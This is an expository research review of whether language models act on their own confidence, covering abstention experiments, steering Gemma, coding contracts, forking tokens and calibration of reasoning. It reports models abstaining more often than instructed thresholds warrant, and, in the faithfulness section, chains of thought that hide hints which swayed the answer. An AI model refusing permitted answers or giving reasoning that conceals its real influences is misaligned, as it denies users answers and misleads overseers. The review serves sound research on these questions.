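If a model's confidence works like a credence, the model should be more willing to answer a question when it is surer of the answer, and less willing when a mistake would cost more. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

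$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of four points, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.8. At 0.7, the expected score for answering is −0.5 (0.7 − 0.3 × 4), and at 0.9 it is 0.5. If the penalty falls to one point, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the model should answer in both cases.

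*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models under different payoffs that lead to the same confidence threshold. In some tests a mistake costs three points, and in others a mistake costs nothing but "I don't know" earns 0.75 points. In both cases, a model does better by answering only when its confidence is above 0.75. A model that weighed its confidence against the payoffs would therefore behave the same way in both, whereas one that had only learned to be cautious when it could lose points would be more cautious in the first.

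*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its chances of being right. An overconfident model could follow the rule perfectly and still score badly. To find out whether a model uses its confidence, researchers therefore have to compare its choices with a separate measure of that confidence, rather than look only at its score.

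### Abstaining on factual questions

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The model had to reply with a single digit, so the researchers used that digit's probability to measure its confidence. They corrected these probabilities by temperature scaling, using a separate set of questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 63.7 per cent of the questions right.

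The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. They told the model to play safe and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, answered 30.0 per cent correctly and answered 13.4 per cent wrongly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1 per cent.

The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence before offering the fifth option, and this confidence predicted when the model would abstain. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. To check that the model wasn't just reacting to some other feature of the questions, they estimated each question's difficulty from 20 further runs with the options in different orders. They also measured how well Wikipedia articles matched each question, and coded its topic and wording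 numerically. When they analyzed all of these together, confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other factor.

Even so, confidence left most of the behaviour unexplained. Confidence alone scored 0.106 on a measure of fit where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate would and 1 means predicting perfectly. GPT-4o also gained only about five percentage points in accuracy by declining more than half of the questions.

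Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. This implicit threshold would suit a penalty of about 3.3 points, though the instructions mentioned no penalty. The estimate is rather sensitive to the analysis. It comes from a fit that accounts for difficulty, but the paper's coefficients for confidence alone imply a threshold of about 56 per cent.

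### Following an instructed threshold

The researchers also told the models which threshold, *T*, to use. The prompt asked the model to silently estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that its answer was right. The model was to give its answer if the estimate was above *T*, and to reply "5", the option to consult an all-knowing model, if it was below. The researchers varied *T* from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

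GPT-4o abstained more often when *T* was higher and when its earlier confidence was lower, and the two had effects of similar size. If $C$ is its confidence as a percentage, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.8\,C - 97.6$$

At 80 per cent confidence this comes to 144 − 97.6, or about 46. A model that followed the instructions exactly would have switched at 80. GPT-4o was therefore too cautious, since it was more likely than not to abstain at thresholds between about 46 and 80, where it should have answered.

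The switch was also gradual. With a small adjustment for difficulty left out, the fitted probability of abstaining is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - T_{50})/31}}$$

When GPT-4o is 80 per cent confident on a question, the formula gives an 18 per cent chance of abstaining if *T* is 0, 75 per cent if *T* is 80, and 85 per cent if *T* is 100. Under the instructions, the model should never abstain when *T* is 0 and always abstain when *T* is 100.

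The researchers found the same general pattern in Google's Gemma 3 27B and in large models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but the thresholds varied a great deal:

| Model | Abstention with no stated threshold | Implicit threshold | Instructed threshold at which a model with 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
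| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

DeepSeek came closest to following the instructions. But these figures depend on how the researchers measured confidence. They chose a temperature for each model that brought its probabilities into line with its accuracy, and a different temperature would have changed GPT-4o's multiplier of 1.8. The multiplier alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o gives its own confidence nearly twice the weight it should. However, the corrected probabilities predicted abstention better than the raw ones did in all four models, which the researchers take as a sign that the corrected probabilities are closer to the estimate the model uses.

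The result also depends on the choice of models and prompts. Kumaran and colleagues tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions when free to do so. With the threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100.

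Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced more than 80 per cent abstention at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not unusual. Choosing it for its response to the threshold also doesn't guarantee that Gemma's abstentions will follow its confidence. But adding confidence to the threshold raised the measure of fit only from 0.342 to 0.368 for Gemma, compared with a rise from 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o. Gemma could follow an instruction about confidence under some wordings, but mostly by abstaining more often regardless of its confidence.

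### Steering Gemma's confidence

The evidence so far shows that confidence and abstention are correlated. To test whether one causes the other, Kumaran and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They did this with Gemma because they could not change GPT-4o's activations.

To build the vector, they selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it was free to abstain. In 25 clear cases, its best answer was far more probable than abstaining (0.64 against 0.12 on average). In 25 close cases, the two were almost equally probable (0.29 and 0.27). The vector was the average of the activations in the clear cases minus their average in the close cases. Adding it should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

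The researchers steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28 per cent of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. Weaker pushes had smaller effects. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered changed much less, from 59.2 per cent under the low-confidence push to 53.7 per cent under the high-confidence one, so steering evidently affected abstention far more than knowledge.

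They estimate that 67 per cent of the vector's effect came from shifting probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26 per cent from changing how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. They conclude that confidence drives the decision to abstain.

### How much of the effect the design builds in

This conclusion is open to doubt because abstaining was option 5, and the model chose it by producing the token "5", which competed with "1" to "4" in the same probability distribution. Anything that made the answers more probable had to make abstaining less probable. The researchers also built the vector from the gap between the best answer and abstaining, so it may just as well represent a willingness to answer as confidence. Adding a willingness to answer would also reduce abstention.

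The estimate of 67 per cent has a similar weakness. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than every answer. Suppose that before steering the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, the averages in this experiment. The gap is 0.12, so if steering shifts it by 0.2 in favour of abstaining, Gemma abstains. The researchers treated this shift as a step between steering and the decision, but the shift and the starting gap together determine by definition whether Gemma abstains, so it would be surprising if most of the effect had not gone through the shift.

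Competition between tokens could also explain why earlier confidence predicts abstention. For example, a model might always give abstaining, the fifth option, a logit of 2. On an easy question, the right answer has a logit of 5 and the other answers 0, so the model answers. On a hard question, all four answers have a logit of 1, so it abstains. Without the fifth option, its confidence would have been about 0.98 on the easy question and 0.25 on the hard one. Its abstentions would closely follow its confidence, even though it only chose the next token in the ordinary way and never compared its confidence with a threshold. An instruction to be more careful might only raise the logit for abstaining.

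Kumaran and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the link between token probabilities and abstention is consistent with abstention depending only on signals closely tied to producing an answer. They also took some precautions with the vector. Gemma had answered correctly in all 50 cases, so the vector did not simply contrast answering with abstaining, and they balanced the cases so that it did not favour one digit. They used activations from runs that offered abstention because, they argue, a steering vector should come from the setting in which it is applied. The vector worked best around layer 31, well before the model computes its final probabilities.

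The researchers' best counter-evidence comes from runs in which the model could not abstain. After each run, they showed the model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, this verbal confidence helped to predict later abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and question features. Token probabilities also helped to predict abstention after they controlled for verbal confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43.

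Verbal confidence was a poor guide to whether the answers were right. The chance that a correct answer received higher verbal confidence than a wrong one was between 0.53 and 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token probabilities did better, at 0.63 to 0.75. If abstention resulted from a simple competition among the four answers and "5", it is not obvious why a separate, less accurate rating would help to predict it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model also evaluates its answer, and that this evaluation influences both the rating and whether the model abstains. But the evaluation need not be an estimate of correctness. A model might rate its answers lower and abstain more often when unfamiliar names came up, whether or not it was usually wrong about them.

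The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer, again without an abstention option. At layer 37 the probes explained 58 per cent of the variation in token probabilities and 39 per cent in verbal confidence. The activations contained nearly all the information that either measure gave about the other, and much more. The same probes detected neither measure at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, so the signal must have depended on the options and not only on the topic.

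These activations also helped to predict which questions Gemma would later decline, beyond what both measures of confidence could predict. Kumaran and colleagues say they don't know what the extra information is, but it was more than a fuller description of the probabilities of the four answers. One would expect some extra information, since a model computes those probabilities from its activations. It matters more that the activations predict abstention before abstaining is an option. This makes it harder to attribute everything to competition from the token "5", although a probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

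A better test of the causal claim would be to build the steering vector from runs in which the model could not abstain, then check whether adding it changes abstention in other runs. The existing steering experiment is strong evidence that something in Gemma's middle layers controls how readily it answers, but weaker evidence that this is confidence in the answer.

### Penalties that models ignore

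In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the models either followed their own inclination or were given a threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set ten models from 2025 the harder task of working out a threshold from the stakes. A correct answer earned one point and abstaining earned none, while the penalty for a wrong answer ranged up to 100 points. The models had to either abstain or give an answer and a confidence figure. The questions came from a primary-school mathematics test, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

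The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. This is appropriate, because a higher penalty does not make an answer more likely to be right. But how often they answered hardly changed either, and they almost never abstained, even when their own stated confidence made answering a very bad bet.

GPT-5-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 0.67 on Humanity's Last Exam when the penalty was ten points or more. At ten points, the threshold for answering is 10/11, or about 0.91. An answer given with a confidence of 0.67 has an expected score of 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63, while abstaining scores zero. Across these high penalties, GPT-5-mini made the choice implied by its stated confidence on only 26 per cent of questions.

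Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use the stated confidence in deciding whether to abstain, but it made almost no difference. Scores improved a great deal when the researchers' program applied the threshold rule for the models. GPT-5-mini's average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from −0.537 to −0.087, with each score divided by $1 + L$ so that large penalties would not swamp small ones. The stated confidence evidently contained useful information that the model had not acted on.

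A model can be right to act against its stated confidence. On the mathematics test, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 0.81, but its answers were nearly always correct. Applying the rule made its score slightly worse, because the rule sometimes required it to withhold correct answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have an internal estimate that fits its decisions better than the confidence it states. Such an estimate could justify GPT-5-nano's decisions, but not easily those of models that kept answering very difficult questions, often wrongly, whatever the penalty.

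*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. Training was more successful: models that earned one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a mistake learned to abstain to different degrees, depending on the penalty. Training a separate model for each penalty gave the best results, outperforming a single model that had to adjust to a changing penalty. But a model trained for one penalty may have acquired only a fixed level of caution. To pass the test of combining its confidence with a new premise, it would have to adjust when told of a different penalty.

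Models can also fail to act on more obvious signs that they should abstain. *UtilityBench* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models struggled to abstain on unanswerable questions even when they had recognised what was wrong with the questions.

### Contracts that models accept or decline

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about models' decisions. The researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if its program worked and lost a dollar if it did not. By design, half the tasks were within the models' abilities, so accepting every contract or declining every contract would make no profit on average.

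Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. All the models were overconfident, and even after repeated failures they continued to predict success more than half the time on average. But their decisions were consistent with their predictions. For each model, and for each amount of money it had made or lost so far, the researchers found the stated probability that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly classified nearly all of the decisions.

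Barkan and colleagues call these decisions approximately rational, given the stated odds. An agent that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success, as the formula gives for $L = 1$. The models' cut-offs were higher than that, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. A cut-off of 0.7, for example, implies that a model's choices weight a loss of one dollar 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as a gain of one dollar.

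This is a fairly undemanding standard of rationality. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to each model's own choices, and a model that accepted 90 per cent of contracts would match a cut-off of zero at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever its confidence. They also worked out from the cut-offs how much each model must value different amounts of money, and note that every model valued more money above less, as a rational agent should. But their formula guarantees this for any set of cut-offs between 0 and 1. If $u(w)$ is the value of having $w$ dollars and $q$ is the cut-off at that point, the formula says

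$$q\,[u(w+1) - u(w)] = (1-q)\,[u(w) - u(w-1)]$$

If one extra dollar has a positive value, so must the next. The real evidence is therefore how well the models' decisions fit their stated odds, which is most informative for models that declined a substantial share of the contracts.

Some models accepted fewer contracts over time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success fell much less, but a small fall would have been enough to take many of its estimates below its cut-off for accepting if most had been just above it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at much the same rate and made almost no profit.

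These results bear on whether models can revise their confidence from experience, though the researchers helped them by stating in the prompt that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. In a separate experiment on longer software tasks, the researchers asked models after every step how likely they were to succeed. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although they could see how the work was going.

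### Why the two results differ

The finding that models bet rationally is compatible with the finding that they ignore penalties, because the experiments varied different things. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed, at a dollar gained for success and a dollar lost for failure, and tested whether a model's choices followed its stated odds. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model changed its threshold when the stakes changed. A model could look rational in the first experiment by accepting contracts at 80 per cent and declining them at 60 per cent, yet keep the same threshold when the penalty for a mistake was ten times as large.

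The order in which a model gives its estimate and its decision may matter even more. In the contract experiment, the required reply was the chance of success followed by "yes" or "no". The estimate was therefore already in the text, available to every layer, when the model decided. After writing 40 per cent, a model only has to continue sensibly, and "yes" would look odd. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked for the best answer and then for a statement of confidence. A model that replied in this order had already decided to answer before it produced the number, so the number may have described the answer without influencing the choice.

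The prompts also encouraged different behaviour. Wang and colleagues told the model to give its best answer, which it could easily take as a request to answer every time. Barkan and colleagues told it to decline any contract it was not confident of completing, and Kumaran and colleagues told it that playing safe was better. People naturally follow hints like these too, but someone who understood the payoffs would not need them. The contracts are in one respect a better test than multiple-choice abstention, because "yes" and "no" do not compete directly with possible solutions to the task.

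Researchers could check whether the models rely on the written estimate by changing "40%" to "90%" before the model decides. They could also ask for the decision first and the estimate afterwards. If the decisions still matched the estimates, and the researchers could rule out that the model had adjusted its estimate to justify its choice, the agreement would be better evidence of a shared internal state. Barkan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models report their confidence reliably, but their design can't distinguish this from models' ability to follow their own written estimates.

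### One use of confidence

If all the favourable interpretations are right, and models abstain because an internal estimate of their own accuracy is too low, that estimate would pass the test of degree, since larger changes in confidence produce larger changes in abstention. It would also combine, at least in some models and under some wordings, with a threshold that someone had just supplied, which would make it more like people's visual uncertainty than like binocular disparity.

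But abstaining is only one use of confidence. A route from low confidence to "I don't know" could be as specialised as the one from disparity to beliefs about depth. Developers can train models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong, which is a reason to expect such a route. A model offered a contract to write a program faces the same decision in a new setting. Whether it is declining a question or a contract, it is deciding whether to attempt the task that its confidence is about.

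A promiscuous state would also affect conclusions about other subjects. Suppose a model thinks that Michael Sugeno probably won the Rosenblatt award, and a user says that the winner's papers are in Tokyo if Sugeno won and in Boston otherwise. The model's confidence should affect which archive it recommends visiting first, how much it advises spending on a non-refundable ticket, and whether it suggests checking the winner's name beforehand. If researchers used steering to lower its confidence that Sugeno won, all of this advice should change together, even though none of it involves declining to answer.

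None of these experiments tested anything so broad. Kumaran and colleagues also minimized deliberation by using models not trained to reason at length and asking them for a single digit. Their experiments don't show whether the same signal determines when a model checks a step, returns to an earlier one or abandons a line of thought.

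## Evidence from written chains of thought

Suppose a historian is trying to date a letter. It mentions a new bridge, and she is 0.9 confident that this is the bridge in the writer's home town. She is 0.6 confident that the bridge opened in 1894 and 0.9 confident that the writer died in 1896. She concludes that the letter dates from between those years. If the three steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

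$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.486$$

The letter could still date from those years if one of the steps is wrong, so the probability is at least 0.49, but the argument gives her little reason to go much higher. If looking up the bridge raised her confidence in the second step to 0.95, the joint probability would rise to 0.77. Making certain of either of the other steps would raise it only to 0.54, so checking the second step is more useful. If she wrote "the bridge opened in 1894" and then forgot her doubt about it, she would put the joint probability at 0.81.

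Researchers can look for similar behaviour in a language model's chain of thought. If the model uses its uncertainty about a step, it should recheck that step or be less confident in its conclusion.

### Confidence from step to step

Theron (2026) tested this directly in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and, after each step, stated their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each solution. It could see the correct solution but not the stated confidence. It picked exactly the right step in 85 of 100 solutions with known mistakes.

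Someone who is 95 per cent confident in each of five independent steps should be about 77 per cent confident in all five. The models' overall confidence did not decline in this way. At the first mistake, it still averaged between 95.1 and 99.9 per cent, almost the same as their confidence in the mistaken step. Llama 3.1 8B's overall confidence fell by ten points or more at only 8.7 per cent of its first mistakes, compared with 4.1 per cent of matching correct steps. In the other three models, it fell that much at no more than 1.6 per cent of first mistakes.

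Theron then replaced the stated figures at the mistaken step and let the models continue. They reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often after a figure of 10 per cent than after 95 per cent. But the low figure also made them abandon good reasoning. When Theron inserted it after a correct step, the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points.

Written doubt can therefore change a model's later reasoning, whether or not the doubt is justified. These models lacked a way to produce it when they needed it. However, they were small, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. A percentage required after every step may also become a formality, so the models could have been less certain than their percentages indicated.

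### Whether the text is faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps correspond to the processes that produced the answer. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they usually look for behaviour that the text does not explain. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two influential approaches from 2023. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the chains themselves by cutting them short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing them. The effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks.

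In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues extended the first approach to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

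Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, giving each 498 questions with and without hints. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer may miss many of them. The exact rates depend on the scoring method, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

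Models can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For instance, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and give a different argument each time. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

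None of these experiments measures how often models report their own uncertainty. Researchers can remove a hint from the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but they cannot remove a model's uncertainty by editing the question. The results still show that a factor can influence an answer without appearing in the text, so a chain of thought with no hedges is weak evidence that uncertainty had no effect. Lanham and colleagues also found that a model's answer sometimes stays the same when researchers change its written reasoning, so a "probably" in the text may not have affected the answer.

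### State over Tokens

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) addresses why writing out reasoning helps a model even if the text does not explain the answer. It proposes that the text stores intermediate results, which later steps use, and that the text can do this without describing how the model reached them. The paper compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The words have to help the person continue, but they need not record all the thinking, and an onlooker might misread them.

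In their notation, $S_k$ is all the text so far and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, which adds one token at each step:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the new token goes on the end. Levy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To get 42, the program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but that list doesn't explain how it got 42. The program could also add 10 to every number it wrote down and subtract 10 whenever it read one back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would be just as useful to the program but would mislead a reader. Similarly, they suggest, "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve a different purpose in a model's computation from the one a reader would assume.

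This is a possibility, and Levy and colleagues do not claim that models normally write in code. They mention that training on ordinary language may encourage models to use words with their usual meanings. Theron's results support this, at least for expressions of doubt, because a low percentage made models more likely to change course, as it might do for a human reader.

At later positions, a model can still use the stored activations from earlier ones. It could recompute everything in them from the text, but they may carry signs of doubt that a reader cannot see in the text. A model may therefore retain doubt that it does not write down, although the whiteboard comparison could also suggest otherwise.

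### Forking tokens

Researchers can recover some of this hidden uncertainty by running the model many times. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) points out that a model's overall probability for an answer depends on every chain of thought it might have written, and not only on the one it did write:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

Here $r$ stands for a possible chain of thought. Suppose a model dating the letter writes "1894" with a probability of 0.6, and always treats whatever date it has written as settled. On 60 per cent of runs it will be nearly certain of an answer based on 1894, and on the rest it will be nearly certain of a different answer. Its uncertainty about the bridge therefore shows only in how its answers vary across runs.

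Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for "forking tokens", which are tokens whose replacement with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. At each token in one answer from GPT-3.5, they substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5 per cent and had the model complete the text 30 times for each. They could then estimate how likely each final answer was before and after each token.

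One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until it began to write a name. It then wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on 19 June 1967, and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara. The model then wrongly claimed that she had appeared in the film in question. Its confidence in its final answer was about 40 per cent at the first token and about 100 per cent at the last.

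In a physics problem, the model wrote an equation whose solution is 8.9, the correct answer. For the next digit, it gave "8" a probability of 29 per cent and "9" a probability of 54 per cent, and it wrote 9.8. The "9" may have been more probable because 9.8 is the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface. After writing 9.8, the model settled on the wrong answer.

Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one abrupt change in the likely outcome on 63 per cent of questions about joining the last letters of names and 43 per cent of questions from a general knowledge test, but on none of the coin-flip questions. Some changes came at apparently trivial points. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

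These cases are fairly good evidence that GPT-3.5 did not use its uncertainty in reasoning. A historian with a credence of 0.4 in the actress's name would not become certain of it by writing it down. If GPT-3.5 had still been using its uncertainty after writing "Mia", it should have gone back to check in some of the continuations, and the probability it gave to Robin Tunney would not have collapsed. But GPT-3.5 is an old model with little training in going back over its work. Newer reasoning models often write "wait" after a claim and try again.

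A low probability at a fork need not reflect doubt about a fact, either. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three arithmetic problems in which a small Llama model chose a common word or punctuation mark and then left out part of the problem. After "There are 4 friends", for example, it wrote a comma and did not count the birthday host. When the researchers reduced the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead and counted the host. The model may have first chosen the comma because commas are common in English.

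### Hedging and rechecking

Reasoning models express doubt in a rather limited vocabulary. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used GPT-5 to study which words accompany doubt in the reasoning of four models. "Wait" was by far the most frequent, at 73.0 per cent, followed by "maybe" at 32.9 per cent. Counting such words is an easy but crude way to measure rechecking. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) warns that its list of backtracking phrases has not yet been validated against human labels, so it does not treat the count as the number of real revisions.

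These words do tend to occur where the model's next-token probabilities are spread out. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain of thought and finds that most of them mark a transition; common ones include "wait", "check" and "hold". The paper suggests that entropy rises when a model goes back to verify its work.

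But high entropy at "wait" only means that the model could easily have written something else at that point. When a sentence ends, there are usually many ways to begin the next, even if the argument so far is beyond doubt. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also finds high entropy at "for", "since" and "given", which don't express doubt. In the example of the letter, the uncertainty that matters is at "1894", before any "wait". A model that used this uncertainty would be more likely to write "wait" after a date it had given a probability of 0.6 than after one it had given 0.99. Researchers would also have to rule out that the model writes "wait" because the date would look doubtful to any reader.

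Models sometimes recheck an answer after their uncertainty has gone. *Oops, Wait* cuts chains of thought short at many points and measures the probability of the correct answer at each. This probability often jumps suddenly. Before the jump, "wait" more often introduces an attempt to revise the reasoning, but afterward the model may write "wait" and check an answer it has effectively already settled on. This is not irrational, since people also double-check answers they are sure of, but rechecking alone is therefore not a sign of doubt. The habit also seems easy to learn. A model trained on only about 1,000 chains of thought used "wait" in some of the same ways as its more heavily trained counterparts, though its use of the word coincided less often with large gains in confidence.

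Expressions of doubt are nonetheless somewhat more common when models are wrong. For one model in *Oops, Wait*, "wait" had an average probability of 25.8 per cent at the start of a paragraph when the final answer was wrong and 15.4 per cent when it was right. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports more hedging on wrong answers in one of two problem sets, after adjusting for length, but no clear difference in self-correction in either. Hedges in final answers are not very informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones.

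The token probabilities themselves can be much more informative. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token as five small models worked through problems. They summarised how it changed over each chain of thought, such as how steeply it fell, and trained a simple classifier to predict from this whether the final answer would be right. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct chains. On school mathematics problems, the best classifier scored a correct chain higher than an incorrect one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did nearly as well using only the first 300 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, the results were less consistent, and for one model they were barely better than chance.

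For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models, the figure on the mathematics problems was 78 per cent. Theron tested the same model on similar problems and found that its stated confidence barely distinguished correct steps from mistaken ones. The best figure for any of Theron's four models was 56 per cent. The comparison is rough, because Grünefeld and colleagues predicted whether the final answer was right, while Theron looked for mistakes at individual steps. Still, it suggests that Llama's token probabilities contained a good deal of information about errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. A classifier outside the model could use that information, but there is no sign that the model used it.

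### Longer reasoning and calibration

If models could use written reasoning to work out how confident to be, reasoning at length should improve their calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models were better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge than comparable models not trained to reason, including on some tests where they were less accurate. The paper attributes the better calibration mainly to the chains of thought.

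However, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that allowing models to reason for longer consistently made them more overconfident. The models had to judge how confident experts are in various claims about climate and health. Reasoning models chose the right level of confidence 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent for a system that could search for evidence, so longer reasoning evidently could not make up for missing facts.

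*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looks at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, calibration error rose by seven percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by two for a Claude model. Any increase in confidence makes calibration worse on such questions, so the result shows that the models became surer of wrong answers as they reasoned for longer, but not that calibration worsens in general.

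These findings are compatible. Some reasoning may bring up alternative answers, while further reasoning adds arguments for the answer the model has already chosen. If a model treated each written step as settled, as GPT-3.5 did with Mia Sara, its answer would appear better supported with every step, even if the steps added no new information.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

Mathematics problems rarely have an agreed probability at each step, so it is hard to tell how uncertain a model should be. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a game in which the correct probabilities are easy to calculate. A player sees four buttons, A to D. One shows red on 90 per cent of presses and green on the rest, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round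 for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and must then name the biased button.

At the start, each button has a probability of 0.25 of being the biased one. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's probability to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

A green result would lower it to about 0.06. The best strategy is always to press the available button that is most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely one at the end. This succeeds in about 68 per cent of games.

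A player can do badly by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they have seen. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with each player's evidence. Sampling loss is how far this rate falls short of the best possible success rate, and inference loss is how far the player's actual success rate falls short of the perfect reasoner's. The 46 people who completed the experiment played 100 games each and were right about 61 per cent of the time. Their sampling loss was 1.5 percentage points and their inference loss was 5.8.

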